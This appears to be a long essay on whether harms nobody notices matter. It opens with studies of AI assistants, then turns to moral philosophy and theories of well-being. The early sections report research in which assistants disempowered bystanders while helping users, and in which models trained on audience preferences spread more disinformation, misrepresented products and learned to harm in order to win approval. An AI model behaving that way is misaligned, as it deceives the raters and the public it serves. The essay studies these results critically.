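An assistant can also hurt bystanders through a series of small favours to its user. It might book every good meeting room for a manager, week after week, until her co-workers can no longer arrange their own work. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) give this example in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. They wanted a way to measure the co-workers' loss without knowing what the co-workers were trying to do.

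They use empowerment, which is roughly how much a person's actions affect what happens next. For a person in state s looking H steps ahead, it is

E(s) = I(her next H actions ; the state after H steps)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. Suppose a bystander on a grid steps north, south, east or west equally often, and each step takes her to a different square. Her position afterwards reveals exactly which way she chose, so her empowerment is 2 bits. If boxes block two of the directions, either blocked move leaves her where she was and her empowerment falls to 1.5 bits. If boxes surround her it is zero.

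Yang and colleagues add up a bystander's empowerment over a whole episode, giving less weight to later moments. They say an assistant disempowers the bystander if this total is lower than it would have been with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. The assistant they study learns to maximise its user's empowerment, and its objective does not include the bystander's.

Their theorem concerns trade-off actions, which leave the user with more empowerment than the reference assistant would and the bystander with less. Suppose the trained assistant takes ten more of these actions than the reference assistant, and each reduces the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.2 bits, for a total loss of at least 2 bits. If everything else the assistant does can gain her at most 1.5 bits, she must end up disempowered. In this form, the theorem is close to simple arithmetic. It gives conditions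 under which small losses add up to a net loss, but doesn't establish how often an assistant will meet them.

Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a set of small simulated worlds in which a user and a bystander walk among walls and boxes towards goals that keep moving. The assistant helps the user by shifting the boxes. Depending on the conditions, it disempowered the bystander in 27% to 96% of the randomly generated layouts.

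With the same walls and boxes, the rate varied widely with the objective the researchers gave the assistant. More capable assistants did not always do more damage. With the right objective, a more capable assistant may find a way to help its user that leaves the bystander's path clear. This is encouraging for developers, who choose the objective.

The 96% is a share of computer-generated mazes in which three agents compete for very little space, so we can't infer from it how often assistants disempower people in offices or hospitals. The simulated bystander also follows a fixed policy. It never complains, works around the assistant or gets its own assistant, whereas real colleagues would soon do at least one of these.

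The measure also has gaps. A bystander who always makes the same move has no empowerment by this definition, however free she is, because her actions carry no information. Someone can also lose some influence over events without being worse off, or be harmed with almost no loss of empowerment. Taking a cent from a customer's account, as the rounding scheme does, leaves almost all of her options open, so her empowerment would barely change.

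No raters took part in this experiment, so it can't show that preference training causes disempowerment. It does give an example, involving a bystander, of the danger that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem describes.

### Training a model to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models on an audience's preferences and compared them with the originals. They used two openly available models with about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news articles.

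For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of twenty people with different biographies, who each said what they thought of the messages and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model to imitate the message most of the audience preferred. In a second version, which they call text feedback, the model also learned to predict what each member of the audience thought. GPT-4o checked new messages for several kinds of bad behaviour. The table gives the percentage of messages with each problem before training and after training with text feedback.

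| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches that misrepresent the product | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Campaign statements with disinformation | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Campaign statements with populist rhetoric | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Posts with disinformation | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Posts that encourage unsafe behaviour | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

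Nine of the ten rates went up. El and Zou's most striking figure, a 189% rise in disinformation, is Qwen's increase from 1.7 to 4.8 posts in a hundred. The relative increases are large mainly because the problems were initially rare. Still, three more such messages in every hundred would add up to a great many across an advertising industry.

Llama's posts were the exception, becoming both more popular and more accurate. Audiences therefore do not always reward falsehood; it depends on what they like. Dishonesty also does not always win more approval. Simpler training without text feedback raised Qwen's rate of misrepresentation by more than half, yet its pitches beat the original model's only 50.1% of the time.

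The audience was simulated, but El and Zou checked one result with real people. Participants chose the trained Llama's sales pitch over the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. This confirms that people shared the simulated customers' preference, but not that they would have kept it if they had known which claims were false.

This is the best evidence here that training on preferences can cause harm, because each model serves as its own comparison. It is weaker as evidence about commercial assistants, because the models were small and learned by imitating winning messages instead of by reinforcement learning against a reward model. Some of the change might also come from further training of any sort, which can weaken a model's earlier safety training. Williams and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, partly address these weaknesses, since they used reinforcement learning and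 also found that models learned to do harm to win a user's approval.

El and Zou's models mostly misled the people who gave the feedback. One trained model told shoppers that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not say. The shoppers saw only the pitches, so this is another case of hidden harm, in which the raters are the victims. Outsiders are affected when a false post spreads or a campaign statement turns voters against a group. El and Zou note that the public usually bears such harm, while the organisation that deploys the model may answer for it only if a court finds it liable.

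## Can right and wrong rest on what victims feel?

A reward model reflects a harm only if someone who gives feedback reacts to it. Some accounts of morality similarly hold that an act is wrong because of how its victims feel about it. These accounts have difficulty with victims who never learn what somebody did to them, and so have no feelings about it. The payments firm's customers are in that position by design. The accounts still have some appeal, since it is easy to see what is bad about frightening a child, and fair to wonder what could be wrong with an act that upsets nobody.

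Philosophers call a view sentimentalist if it explains morality by emotions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* distinguishes what a moral judgment consists in from what kind of fact, if any, makes it true. Someone can think that judging an act wrong is a kind of anger without thinking that the victim's anger makes it wrong. Garrett Cullity, in *As You Were*, similarly distinguishes what makes an act wrong from what entitles somebody to believe that it is. A victim's distress is often good evidence of a wrong, but the sentimentalist claim at issue here is the stronger one that the victim's feelings are the reason the act is wrong.

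### Three versions and one theft

Suppose a cleaner takes $50 from an old man's desk. He never counts his money, and he dies years later without having missed it.

If wrongness depends on the feelings that victims actually have, the cleaner did nothing wrong, but a clumsier cleaner whom the old man caught taking the same sum would have. Stranger still, a neighbour could have made the innocent act wrong by telling the old man about it. Appealing to the fear that theft causes in other people does not help this version, because nobody else found out about this theft either.

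In a more careful version, right and wrong depend on the feelings that victims would have if they knew the facts. The old man would have been angry, so the theft was wrong. This gives the right answer for most people, but the answer depends on each victim's temperament. If the old man were so timid that he would only have blamed himself for leaving the money out, then by this test the cleaner would have done nothing wrong. And a baker who knows all the facts may be furious at losing trade to a better shop across the road, although her rival has done her no wrong.

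The last version appeals to feelings that would be warranted, even if nobody has them or ever would. The old man would have been right to resent the theft, whether or not he was timid, but the baker would not be right to resent the competition.

| | Actual feelings | Feelings if informed | Warranted feelings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft that the owner never discovers | not wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Undiscovered theft from a man who would only blame himself | not wrong | not wrong | wrong |
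| Better shop that infuriates a rival | wrong | wrong | not wrong |

Warranted feelings give the verdicts that most people would expect, but a sentimentalist who relies on them has to explain what warrants resentment. (Whether the theft left the old man worse off is a separate question, which turns on whether something can be bad for a person who never finds out.)

### Adam Smith on the dead

Adam Smith gave the classic account of how one person comes to share another's feelings in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). Nobody can feel another person's pain directly, so an onlooker imagines being in the sufferer's situation and feels a weaker version of what she would feel there. Smith calls this sympathy, and he uses the word for sharing any emotion, including anger. For Smith, approving of somebody's emotion means imagining their situation and finding that one fully shares the emotion.

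Adam Smith's account of sympathy in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* limits what a victim's resentment can establish. A friend who has suffered an injury wants others to share his anger, but they disapprove if it goes further than they can follow. People who see a man in a rage without knowing what provoked him tend to side with whoever he is shouting at. Smith later says that an act deserves punishment if an impartial spectator would share the resentment against it.

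Smith also holds that sympathy responds to a person's situation more than to the feelings he shows. An onlooker can therefore feel something that the person does not. She blushes for a man too rude to be embarrassed. She pities a man who has lost his reason, although he laughs and sings, and Smith writes that her anguish "cannot be the reflection of any sentiment of the sufferer." A mother listening to her sick baby feels its discomfort and her own fear of what may follow, while the baby feels only the discomfort.

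Smith's extreme case is the dead. People pity them for losing the sunlight, lying in a cold grave and fading from their friends' memories. Smith is sure that none of this affects the happiness of the dead. He says the pity comes from an illusion, in which onlookers imagine "our own living souls in their inanimated bodies." Harpham (2021) concludes in *Reflections on Smith's Sympathy and the Dread of Death* that this fellow-feeling can bear no relation to anything the dead feel. Smith then applies the same idea to murder, where onlookers share a resentment that they imagine on the dead man's behalf.

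The old man at his desk is a milder case of the same kind. He is content, but anyone who saw the cleaner's hand in the drawer would be indignant for him. A sentimentalist who follows Smith can therefore condemn the theft, but only by appealing to the spectator's feelings instead of the old man's. That means giving up the claim that wrongness rests on what victims feel, though it could still rest on what somebody would feel. Smith could accept this, since he never treated a victim's feelings as decisive.

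But the same act of imagination leads people to pity a corpse for being cold, which by Smith's own account is a mistake. If imagination misleads them about the grave, we need a reason to think it doesn't mislead them about the desk. The obvious reason, which may well be right, is that the cleaner took something that belonged to the old man, whereas a corpse loses nothing by being cold. That reason appeals to a fact about property or loss, and no longer to anybody's sympathy.

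John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1861), traced the sense of justice to an animal urge to hit back, which becomes moral when people feel it on behalf of society at large. He added that a person whose resentment is a moral feeling considers whether an act is blameable before he allows himself to resent it.

P. F. Strawson, in "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), described resentment as a reaction to the attitude behind an act. If someone treads on my hand by accident, it hurts as much as if he does it out of contempt, but I resent only the contempt. Indignation, for Strawson, is the same reaction on behalf of somebody else. This helps somewhat with the rounding scheme. A cent is trivial, but the firm's willingness to take other people's money need not be, and hiding it well doesn't make it less serious.

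### How people judge acts that seem to hurt nobody

Psychologists have studied whether people need a victim to condemn something. Schein and Gray (2018), in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, begin with a sentence about a man who "intentionally gished the little girl, who cried." Nobody knows what gishing is, but readers immediately judge it immoral. Schein and Gray think readers are responding to a pattern in which someone with intentions damages someone who can suffer. They call this pattern dyadic because it takes two parties, and they use "harm" only for cases that fit it, which excludes a leg broken in a fall on the ice.

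On their theory, people condemn an act in proportion to how far it breaks a norm, how bad it makes them feel and how much harm they perceive in it. Perceived harm and condemnation also reinforce each other, so people come to see harm in acts they already think are wrong. For example, Dr Kellogg, known for his breakfast cereal, condemned masturbation and endorsed the claim that it had done humanity more damage than either plague or war.

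The theory describes how people judge, so someone could accept all of it and still think that Kellogg was wrong about both the damage and the morals. Schein and Gray stress that by harm they mean perceived harm. One turkey farmer they discuss sees a rich mental life in his birds, while another, who keeps his in tiny cages, sees only economics. In a more recent review, *Morality in Our Mind and Across Cultures and Politics*, Gray and Pratt (2024) argue that people everywhere base their perceptions of harm on intention, causation and suffering, but that culture affects what they count as an instance. In *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims*, Womick, Kubin and colleagues report twelve studies that attribute much political disagreement to different assumptions about who is especially vulnerable.

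If the theory is right, victims who don't know what has happened to them are at a disadvantage, because people condemn an act less when its victim shows little suffering or when the chain of causes is hard to follow. Schein and Gray cite research in which people blamed a company less for raising the price of a life-saving drug if it did so by selling the drug to an intermediary. When a rounding rule buried in software affects a million contented customers, they show little suffering and the cause is hard to see.

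The main evidence against the theory comes from stories about acts designed to have no victim. In *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993) interviewed 360 adults and children, half of them rich and half poor, in two Brazilian cities and Philadelphia. In one story, a family eats its dog after a car kills it. In another, a woman cuts up an old national flag to clean her bathroom. The interviewers asked whether anyone was hurt, whether the person in the story should be "stopped or punished in any way," and whether such a custom would be all right in another country.

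Adults named a victim other than the person in the story only 13% of the time. Many still condemned the acts. When adults said that nobody was hurt but that the sight would bother them, 51% of their answers favoured stopping or punishing the person. The figure was 16% for students in Philadelphia and 78% for poorer adults in the same city. Outside the student groups, how much an act bothered people predicted their moral judgments better than whether they thought it was harmful.

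One of the stories resembles the case of the old man. A son promises his dying mother that he will visit her grave every week, but then he is too busy to go. Only 11% of adults said that this might hurt anyone besides the son, and those who did mostly mentioned the mother's spirit. Yet 42% said that a country where people commonly did this would have a bad custom. So at least 31% of the adults condemned the practice without naming any victim except perhaps the son. The condemnation was mild, since only a fifth wanted anyone to stop or punish the son. Still, it suggests that ordinary people can think a promise is binding even when the person it was made to can no longer feel let down.

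Jonathan Haidt interprets such results to mean that people react first and look for reasons afterwards, so they often cite harm to excuse a verdict they have already reached. His best-known example is Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who have sex once, in secret and with contraception, and are not harmed by it. People reportedly insisted that this was wrong even after running out of reasons, which Haidt calls moral dumbfounding.

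*The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (Royzman, Kim and Leeman, 2015) reports three studies in which people tended not to believe that the siblings' act was harmless. Once the researchers allowed for this and for people's other moral standards, the share who were truly dumbfounded fell to about zero. Haidt's original study remains unpublished, although *Moral Dumbfounding*, a set of course notes on the evidence, mentions later support for its finding that people are more often dumbfounded when their minds are busy with another task.

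That reply works less well against the 1993 interviews, where the researchers did ask whether anyone was hurt. Schein and Gray answer that an unhurried question picks up considered opinions, whereas people perceive harm intuitively and need effort to see an act as harmless. They may be right, but if a person who says that nobody was hurt can still count as having perceived harm, the theory becomes much harder to test. *Volkswagen moral psychology*, a reply from the blog of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, asks whether a theory that reduces all moral concerns to harm is too good to be true.

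Which reading is correct affects how far one can rely on raters to object on a stranger's behalf, though it won't settle whether the cleaner acted wrongly. If Haidt is right, raters may object to a theft that hurts nobody, but they may object just as firmly to a harmless meal.

### One complaint at a time

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism takes account of the victim's point of view without relying on her feelings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, his test is that an act is wrong if it would break any set of principles for general behaviour that nobody could reasonably reject. Applying the test means comparing the reasons each affected person would have to object to a principle with the reasons other people would have to object to the alternatives. An objection is reasonable only if nobody else has a weightier objection to the alternatives.

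The old man has a strong reason to reject a principle that lets cleaners take his money when he won't notice. He has this reason even if he never learns of the theft, so unaware victims present no special difficulty. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) now regrets the name "contractualism" because it suggests that morality depends on an agreement. He bases morality on facts about the reasons people have, and those facts hold whether or not anyone is asked.

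Diffuse harms are much harder for Scanlon to account for. People may object only on their own behalf, and he compares their objections one at a time, so many small complaints never add up to a large one. His best-known example gives a good reason for this rule. A transmitter has fallen on an engineer called Jones during the World Cup final, and rescuing him would interrupt the match for a huge audience. Most people agree that no number of disappointed viewers could justify leaving Jones in agony.

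The same rule can be applied to the rounding scheme, assuming the firm has a single owner. Each customer can complain of losing a cent if a principle permits the scheme, and the owner can complain of missing out on $10,000 if a principle forbids it. When complaints are compared one at a time, the owner's is much bigger than any customer's. Hers would still be much bigger if the firm took two cents from each customer and wasted half the money, so that the customers lost $20,000 in total and she gained $10,000.

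Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, discusses a case with higher stakes. One of forty million Californians will die unless a man called Bob loses his leg. If each Californian may complain only of a one in forty million chance of death, a risk like those people often take when crossing a road, Bob's complaint seems stronger, so he keeps his leg and somebody dies.

Contractualists have several answers. The most promising for the rounding scheme is that a complaint need not be about money or well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a rule that distributes burdens by race. A person can object to what the rule implies about her, even if a lottery would have given her the same burden. Similarly, a customer can object to a rule that lets others take her property whenever they expect her not to notice. Her objection is about who controls her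 money, and it would be just as serious if she were the only customer the firm took a cent from. This seems a good answer to theft, but it helps less when a factory's smoke slightly spoils the view for a million people, because the factory took nothing that was theirs.

Another answer is that Scanlon's test concerns general principles, and a general permission to skim accounts would cost each customer far more than one cent. If fifty firms each took a cent a day from a customer, she would lose $182.50 a year. But a firm with a million accounts would bring its owner $3.65 million a year under the same permission, so the owner's complaint against a ban grows along with the customer's complaint against the permission. The answer succeeds only if the yearly loss matters more to some customer than the millions do to the owner, which might be true if the customer can't pay her heating bill.

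Contractualists could also let complaints add up, but then enough football fans would outweigh Jones. A compromise called the Relevance View adds up smaller complaints only when they are serious enough to be relevant to the largest one. This view favors Jones over the fans and may let many broken arms count against a broken leg, but a cent is hardly relevant to $10,000. In a thesis on the problem, Van Gils also argues that the Relevance View works only when there are at most two groups of competing claimants.

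Scanlon has never claimed to have solved this. In 2002 he said that he found the part of his book about aggregation the least satisfactory, as Zhang (2024) notes in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*.

### What sympathy would miss

In the 2025 post *Social drives 1*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposes that people have an innate drive that makes it pleasant when their friends or idols seem happy and unpleasant when they seem to suffer. He calls the resulting reward signal in the brain "Sympathy Reward." It can fire when a person merely thinks about a distant friend. Byrnes hopes that understanding such drives will help researchers align future AI systems.

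He lists five ways in which the signal can be absent or weak when someone is suffering. The observer may not be thinking about the sufferer. She may be looking at him without seeing him as a person, for instance because she is staring at a deformity. She may regard him as an enemy, in which case his pain feels good to her. He may seem unimportant to her, or he may seem to be doing well when he is not.

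Because another person's pain is unpleasant to witness, the drive also rewards looking away, and Byrnes thinks that people find reasons to do so, persuading themselves that the sufferer is fine or doesn't matter. To him the puzzle is why anyone keeps looking, and part of his answer is a separate "Approval Reward," the pleasure of having others think well of you. The drive can also be triggered when it shouldn't be, as when somebody worries about a teddy bear, and a good actor can exploit it by faking feelings.

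The undiscovered theft shows another limit of sympathy. The old man really feels fine, so even a cleaner who is fond of him and watches him closely would feel no pang. Sympathy would also give her a reason not to confess, because the news would upset him. Byrnes gives similar examples. In one, sympathy provides some motive to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy person's drink against his wishes. He thinks people mostly refrain because they care about approval. Caring about approval protects a victim only if the person tempted imagines how others would react.

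The neuroscience in these posts is conjecture, and Byrnes argues largely from everyday experience. But any motive that depends on noticing how others feel would have these gaps, whether or not the neuroscience is right. Sympathy also doesn't explain all condemnation. A commenter on the sequel, *Social drives 2*, points out that people sometimes punish harmless breaches of norms, such as bad taste in clothes.

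### Does warranted resentment presuppose a wrong?

The central objection to sentimentalism about victims is a dilemma. If wrongness depends on what victims actually feel, the cleaner did nothing wrong. If it depends on what feelings are warranted, the theory needs an account of what warrants them, and the natural answer is that the cleaner wronged the old man. The theory is then circular, because it explains wrongness by warranted resentment and warranted resentment by wrongness. Even if both explanations are true, they don't help anyone who doesn't already know whether it is wrong to take a cent that nobody will miss.

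What victims would feel if they knew all the facts doesn't offer a middle position between the two. If the old man had learned that the cleaner stole from him, he would have been angry because he thought the theft was wrong. It would be very odd for him to think that his anger made it wrong.

"Warranted" has to mean that the resentment fits the act, not simply that there is good reason to feel it. If a doctor had told the old man that another fit of anger might kill him, he would have had an excellent reason not to resent the theft, but the theft would have been just as wrong. Philosophers call a reason like the doctor's warning the wrong kind of reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* describes a family of views that analyse value by the attitudes that fit a thing.

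Some sentimentalists accept that their theory is circular but deny that this is a problem. Christine Tappolet, in *Values and Emotions*, argues that an emotion is appropriate when it corresponds to the evaluative facts, and that the theory is still informative if read as an account of how people come to know those facts. This is plausible, but it makes resentment a way of detecting wrongs, which then exist whether or not anyone detects them.

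A better reply uses Smith's impartial spectator. The sentimentalist describes a judge instead of saying which resentment is warranted. An act is wrong if someone who knew all the facts, had nothing to gain, paid attention to everyone involved and had ordinary human sympathies would resent it on the victim's behalf. None of these qualifications relies on the idea of right or wrong, so the definition is not circular. The spectator would resent the theft from the old man, however timid he was. She would not share the baker's fury, because she would also imagine herself as the rival and as the rival's customers. She counts the victims' own feelings, if they have any, among the facts.

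Appealing to a spectator who knows all the facts and has nothing at stake is the best the sentimentalist can do, and it is quite good. One difficulty is that such spectators may disagree. A poorer adult and a student in Philadelphia could both meet these conditions and still react differently to the woman who cut up her flag. If the theorist then adds qualifications until the spectator gives the verdicts he thinks correct, he is already relying on a view about what is wrong.

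The other difficulty is that the spectator can't imagine being a million customers at once. She can imagine being one, and she may well resent the firm's contempt for that customer's property. But if ordinary human sympathy is all she has, she may be no angrier about a million victims than about ten, much as the shoppers near Atlanta offered hardly more for 200,000 birds than for 2,000. To do better, she would have to count the victims and apply a rule for when small losses together outweigh a large one, and her sympathies don't supply that rule.

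## Can something be bad for a person who never finds out?

The cleaner who took $50 from the old man's desk may have wronged him without making his life any worse. He never missed the money, so whether the theft was bad for him depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it. Philosophers call how well a life goes in this sense welfare or well-being, and they distinguish it from moral goodness. Heathwood, in *Happiness and Well-Being*, imagines a student called Korva who gives up factory-farmed meat because she thinks buying it is wrong. She enjoys her meals less, sees less of her friends and becomes less healthy. If she is right, her life is morally better than it would have been, but worse for her.

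A theory of welfare is about what is good or bad for people in itself, apart from its effects. Heathwood tests for this by imagining that somebody gets a thing without its usual effects. If a lottery winner immediately loses every penny in a foolish investment, winning seems to have done her no good, which suggests that money benefits people only through what it brings them. By this test, the old man's $50 was worth only what he would have got from having it.

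### Three theories and two victims

Philosophers usually follow Derek Parfit in sorting theories of welfare into three families. *The Folk Theory of Well-Being* (Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues, 2024) defines them roughly as follows.

- **Hedonism:** a life goes well for a person if pleasant experiences outweigh unpleasant ones.
- **Desire-satisfaction theories:** a life goes well for a person if she gets what she wants. Few philosophers count every desire, since a thirsty woman who mistakes liquid soap for lemonade gains nothing by drinking it. Many count only the desires she would have if she knew the facts.
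- **Objective-list theories:** a life goes well for a person if it contains certain goods, such as loving relationships, developed talents and success, whatever she feels or wants.

Suppose a man's wife and friends secretly despise him, but they pretend so well that he never finds out and his life is exactly as pleasant as it would be if they loved him. A hedonist has to say he is no worse off. A desire theorist can say he is worse off, because he wants his wife and friends to care about him and they don't. He is also worse off on almost any objective list theory, because he lacks the love and friendship he thinks he has.

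The payments firm's customer, who loses a cent without noticing, is a harder case. One more cent would not have changed how she felt, so hedonists see no loss. On a desire theory, the answer depends on what she wants. If she wants money only for what it buys, and can still buy the same things, the firm has frustrated no desire that matters. If she also wants, for its own sake, that nobody should help themselves to her money, the firm has frustrated that desire, and taking two cents would have frustrated it too. Objective lists differ on whether to include wealth. Bronsteen and colleagues mention it as a possible item, and on a list that includes it she is very slightly worse off, but Heathwood's test would remove it.

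| | Man whose friends secretly despise him | Customer who loses a cent unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | No worse off | No worse off |
| Desire satisfaction | Worse off, if he wants real friends | Worse off only if she wants, for its own sake, that nobody take her money |
| Objective list | Worse off | Slightly worse off or no worse off, depending on the list |

Hedonists can accept that something can be bad for a person who never finds out about it. *Death does not harm the one who dies*, a paper defending the ancient view that death is not bad for the dead, discusses two examples. In Ben Bradley's example, Jack intercepts some money meant for Will. Will never hears of it, but the money would have made him happy, so losing it is bad for him. In Fred Feldman's, a girl grows up in a country that forbids girls to read. She does laundry, raises children and dies reasonably satisfied, never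 knowing that she would have been a successful and much happier poet. Neither victim feels pain as a result, but each has a less pleasant life than they could have had.

The same is true of the job applicant whose former employer wrote her a spiteful reference, if she would have enjoyed the job. All three families can therefore agree that many unaware people are worse off. They disagree only about losses that leave a person's experience exactly as it would have been.

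### Would you plug in?

The best-known argument about such cases comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagines a machine that can give people any experience they like. A person who plugs in floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain and believes she is writing a great novel or making a friend. She forgets that she ever plugged in. Nozick asks whether you would plug in for life, and expects you to refuse.

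His target was hedonism, but Hawkins (2016), in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*, points out that the argument would work equally well against any theory on which only mental states are good or bad for people in themselves. She calls all such theories experientialism and sets out the argument like this:

1. If experientialism is true, most people who hear about the machine will want to sign up.
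2. Most people who hear about it do not want to sign up.
3. Therefore, experientialism is false.

The second premise is a factual claim, and in 2016 Hawkins knew of no rigorous test of it. Bronsteen and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which 77% of professional philosophers said they would not enter the machine, but philosophers may not be typical.

The first premise is harder to defend. Experientialism is a theory about what is good for people, and people often choose things for reasons other than their own good. Somebody might refuse because she doubts that any machine could work so well, or because she wants to go on helping others. (Nozick tried to exclude the wish to help by stipulating that nobody else needs her.) Hawkins says that she would refuse because she would never learn what became of the people she loves, and that she would want to know this whether or not knowing was good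 for her. If most people refuse for reasons like hers, experientialism could still be true.

Nozick's defenders could reply that only self-interested refusals to enter the experience machine should count. But to identify those refusals, they would need a theory of welfare to tell them which desires concern a person's own welfare. Assuming one here would beg the question against the experientialist.

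Refusals may also reflect status quo bias, people's tendency to overvalue whatever they already have. Felipe De Brigard tested this by reversing the story, asking students to imagine that they had been living in a machine all along and could now leave. Some read that their real lives were good, some that they were bad, and some read nothing about them. Their answers varied with what they had read, and many preferred to stay. If people are reluctant both to enter the machine and to leave it, they may simply dislike large changes.

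Hawkins thinks De Brigard's results do not bear on experientialism. The students in his study imagined that the machine had given them their own ordinary lives, whereas Nozick's machine offers the best experiences possible. Opponents of experientialism need only deny that the best life in the machine is the best life there is. They can accept that a destitute orphan would do well to plug in.

Hawkins prefers a version, adapted from Roger Crisp, in which nobody has to choose whether to enter the machine. Molly has a long and happy life in the real world. Scientists connect her twin, Polly, to a machine at birth and give her experiences identical to Molly's, moment by moment, until both die content at 100. An experientialist must say that the twins' lives were equally good for them. Anyone who thinks Molly's was better rejects experientialism, and here fear of the machine or attachment to their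 own present life can't be the reason.

### Does what matters have to enter experience?

There is more than one way to explain why Molly's life was better. Suppose both twins wanted to visit Japan. Molly went, while Polly only had experiences like those of being there. Polly's life may have been worse because she never went, in which case the facts matter, or because she was wrong about where she had been, in which case knowledge matters. Hawkins shows how these explanations differ by comparing four lives that are otherwise alike. The table gives the results for a desire theory, in which only the facts matter, and for a theory in which only knowledge matters.

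| What happens to a person's desire | Desire theory | Knowledge theory |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied, and she knows it | Better | Better |
| Satisfied, but she never knows | Better | Worse |
| Frustrated, and she knows it | Worse | Better |
| Frustrated, but she never knows | Worse | Worse |

Both theories imply that the man whose friends despise him is worse off, but they differ about whether telling him would help. If only the facts matter, learning the truth would not change his misfortune, but if knowledge matters, it would improve his life in one respect, however much it hurt. The knowledge theory gives little reason to think that the payments firm's customer is worse off for not knowing. Hawkins sees no benefit in knowing how many ants live in her backyard, and knowing a bank balance to the last cent seems about as unimportant.

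James Griffin coined the term "experience requirement" for the principle that nothing is good or bad for a person unless it affects their experience. Philosophers often confuse it with experientialism, the claim that the things that are good or bad for a person are mental states. The experience requirement doesn't specify what those things are, only that they must affect the person's experience to count.

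One can therefore reject experientialism and keep the requirement. Hawkins describes, without defending, a view on which the things that are good for people are real events and relationships that they know about. On this view, Molly's trip to Japan was good for her because it happened and she knew it did. Polly had no trip to know about, so her life was worse. The view also implies that the man with false friends lacks the good of real friends, which he would have known about, but that the false friends' contempt is not a further evil in his life, because he doesn't know about it.

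The requirement can be worded more or less strictly. McMahan (1988), in *Death and the Value of Life*, defines a narrow version, on which an event can be bad for a person only if he experiences it as bad. That would mean it was not bad for Will that Jack intercepted his money. Hedonists do better with a looser version, on which an event can also be bad for a person if it deprives him of pleasure he would have had.

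Whether Wayne Sumner's theory keeps the experience requirement depends on how the requirement is worded. Sumner identifies welfare with authentic happiness, meaning happiness that does not rest on false beliefs about things that matter to the person, or on values instilled by others through indoctrination or exploitation. On this view nobody can have welfare without being happy, so Sumner says he keeps the requirement. But a deceived person can still be worse off than she thinks because of facts she never learns, so Hawkins says Sumner rejects the requirement as most people understand it.

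By Sumner's test, a person knows enough if further information would not change her evaluation of her life. The man would probably reconsider his life if he learned what his friends say about him, but the customer would hardly conclude from the missing cent that her life had gone worse than she thought, though it would annoy her.

Petersen (2008), in *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?*, objects to Sumner's view that happiness must rest on true beliefs to count, because false beliefs can also make people miserable. Suppose a man points a gun at your head, counts to ten and walks away. The gun was a toy, so your terror rested on a false belief. If feelings based on false beliefs don't count, those ten seconds were not bad for you, which is absurd. Sumner could require true beliefs only for happiness, but he would then have to explain why misery is different.

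### Betrayals that nobody discovers

Before Nozick proposed his machine, Nagel (1970) used a more ordinary case in *Death*. He describes a man whose friends betray him, ridicule him behind his back and despise him while treating him politely. If what the man doesn't know can't hurt him, none of this is a misfortune for him. Nagel finds that conclusion drastic and asks what assumptions could lead to it. He thinks that good and bad fortune often depend more on a person's history and possibilities than on his state at a given moment. His example is an intelligent adult left with the mind of a contented infant by a brain injury. The man doesn't mind his condition, but most people would call it a terrible misfortune for him.

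The brain injury case shows that a person can suffer a misfortune without minding it. It doesn't refute hedonism, because the man's adult life might have contained more pleasure than his infantile one. Shelly Kagan's deceived businessman is a harder case for hedonism. He dies believing that his family loves him, his community respects him and his business is thriving. In fact, his wife was unfaithful, his children and neighbours were using him, and his partner had been stealing from the firm, which was about to go bankrupt. Kagan compares him with a second man who had the same experiences but whose beliefs about his life were true. Most people think the second man had the better life, although hedonism ranks the two equally.

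Petersen, drawing on Feldman, replies that readers may not be imagining the case as described. In real life people are poor actors and victims grow suspicious, so anyone deceived on this scale would usually find out and be miserable. Readers who think the businessman's life went badly may be responding to a discovery that the story rules out. Weijers (2017), in *Has the deceived businessman been deceiving philosophers?*, adds that contempt would probably show in small ways, such as a less tender hug, and that people have experience only of betrayals that somebody uncovered.

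*Death does not harm the one who dies* recounts a case that John Martin Fischer devised to rule out any possibility of discovery. Your friends betray you, then arrange for a man called White to watch over you and stop you if you are ever about to find out. He never has to, because nobody reveals the betrayal. Fischer thinks the betrayal harmed you even though you could not have discovered it.

David Suits compares White to a safety precaution. Firing a gun carelessly is risky, but firing it where it can't hit anybody isn't, and Suits thinks White removes the danger of a betrayal in the same way, so that no real betrayal is left. Fischer answers that a shot that can't hit anyone harms nobody, while people have an interest in their reputation whether or not they learn of an attack on it. A hedonist will deny that people have any interest in their reputation apart from its effects on their experience,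 which returns the two sides to their original disagreement.

Even when White's story rules out any risk of discovery, readers still remember betrayals that did come out. The hedonist's best reply is therefore to explain where our intuitions come from. Fanciullo develops this reply into reliabilist hedonism, on which people's intuitions about what is good for them track what has reliably led to enjoyment in their experience. Friendship usually brings pleasure and betrayal usually brings pain, so people come to regard one as good and the other as bad even when the usual effects are missing. This is plausible as psychology, but if hedonists explain away every contrary intuition this way, it is hard to see what could count against their theory.

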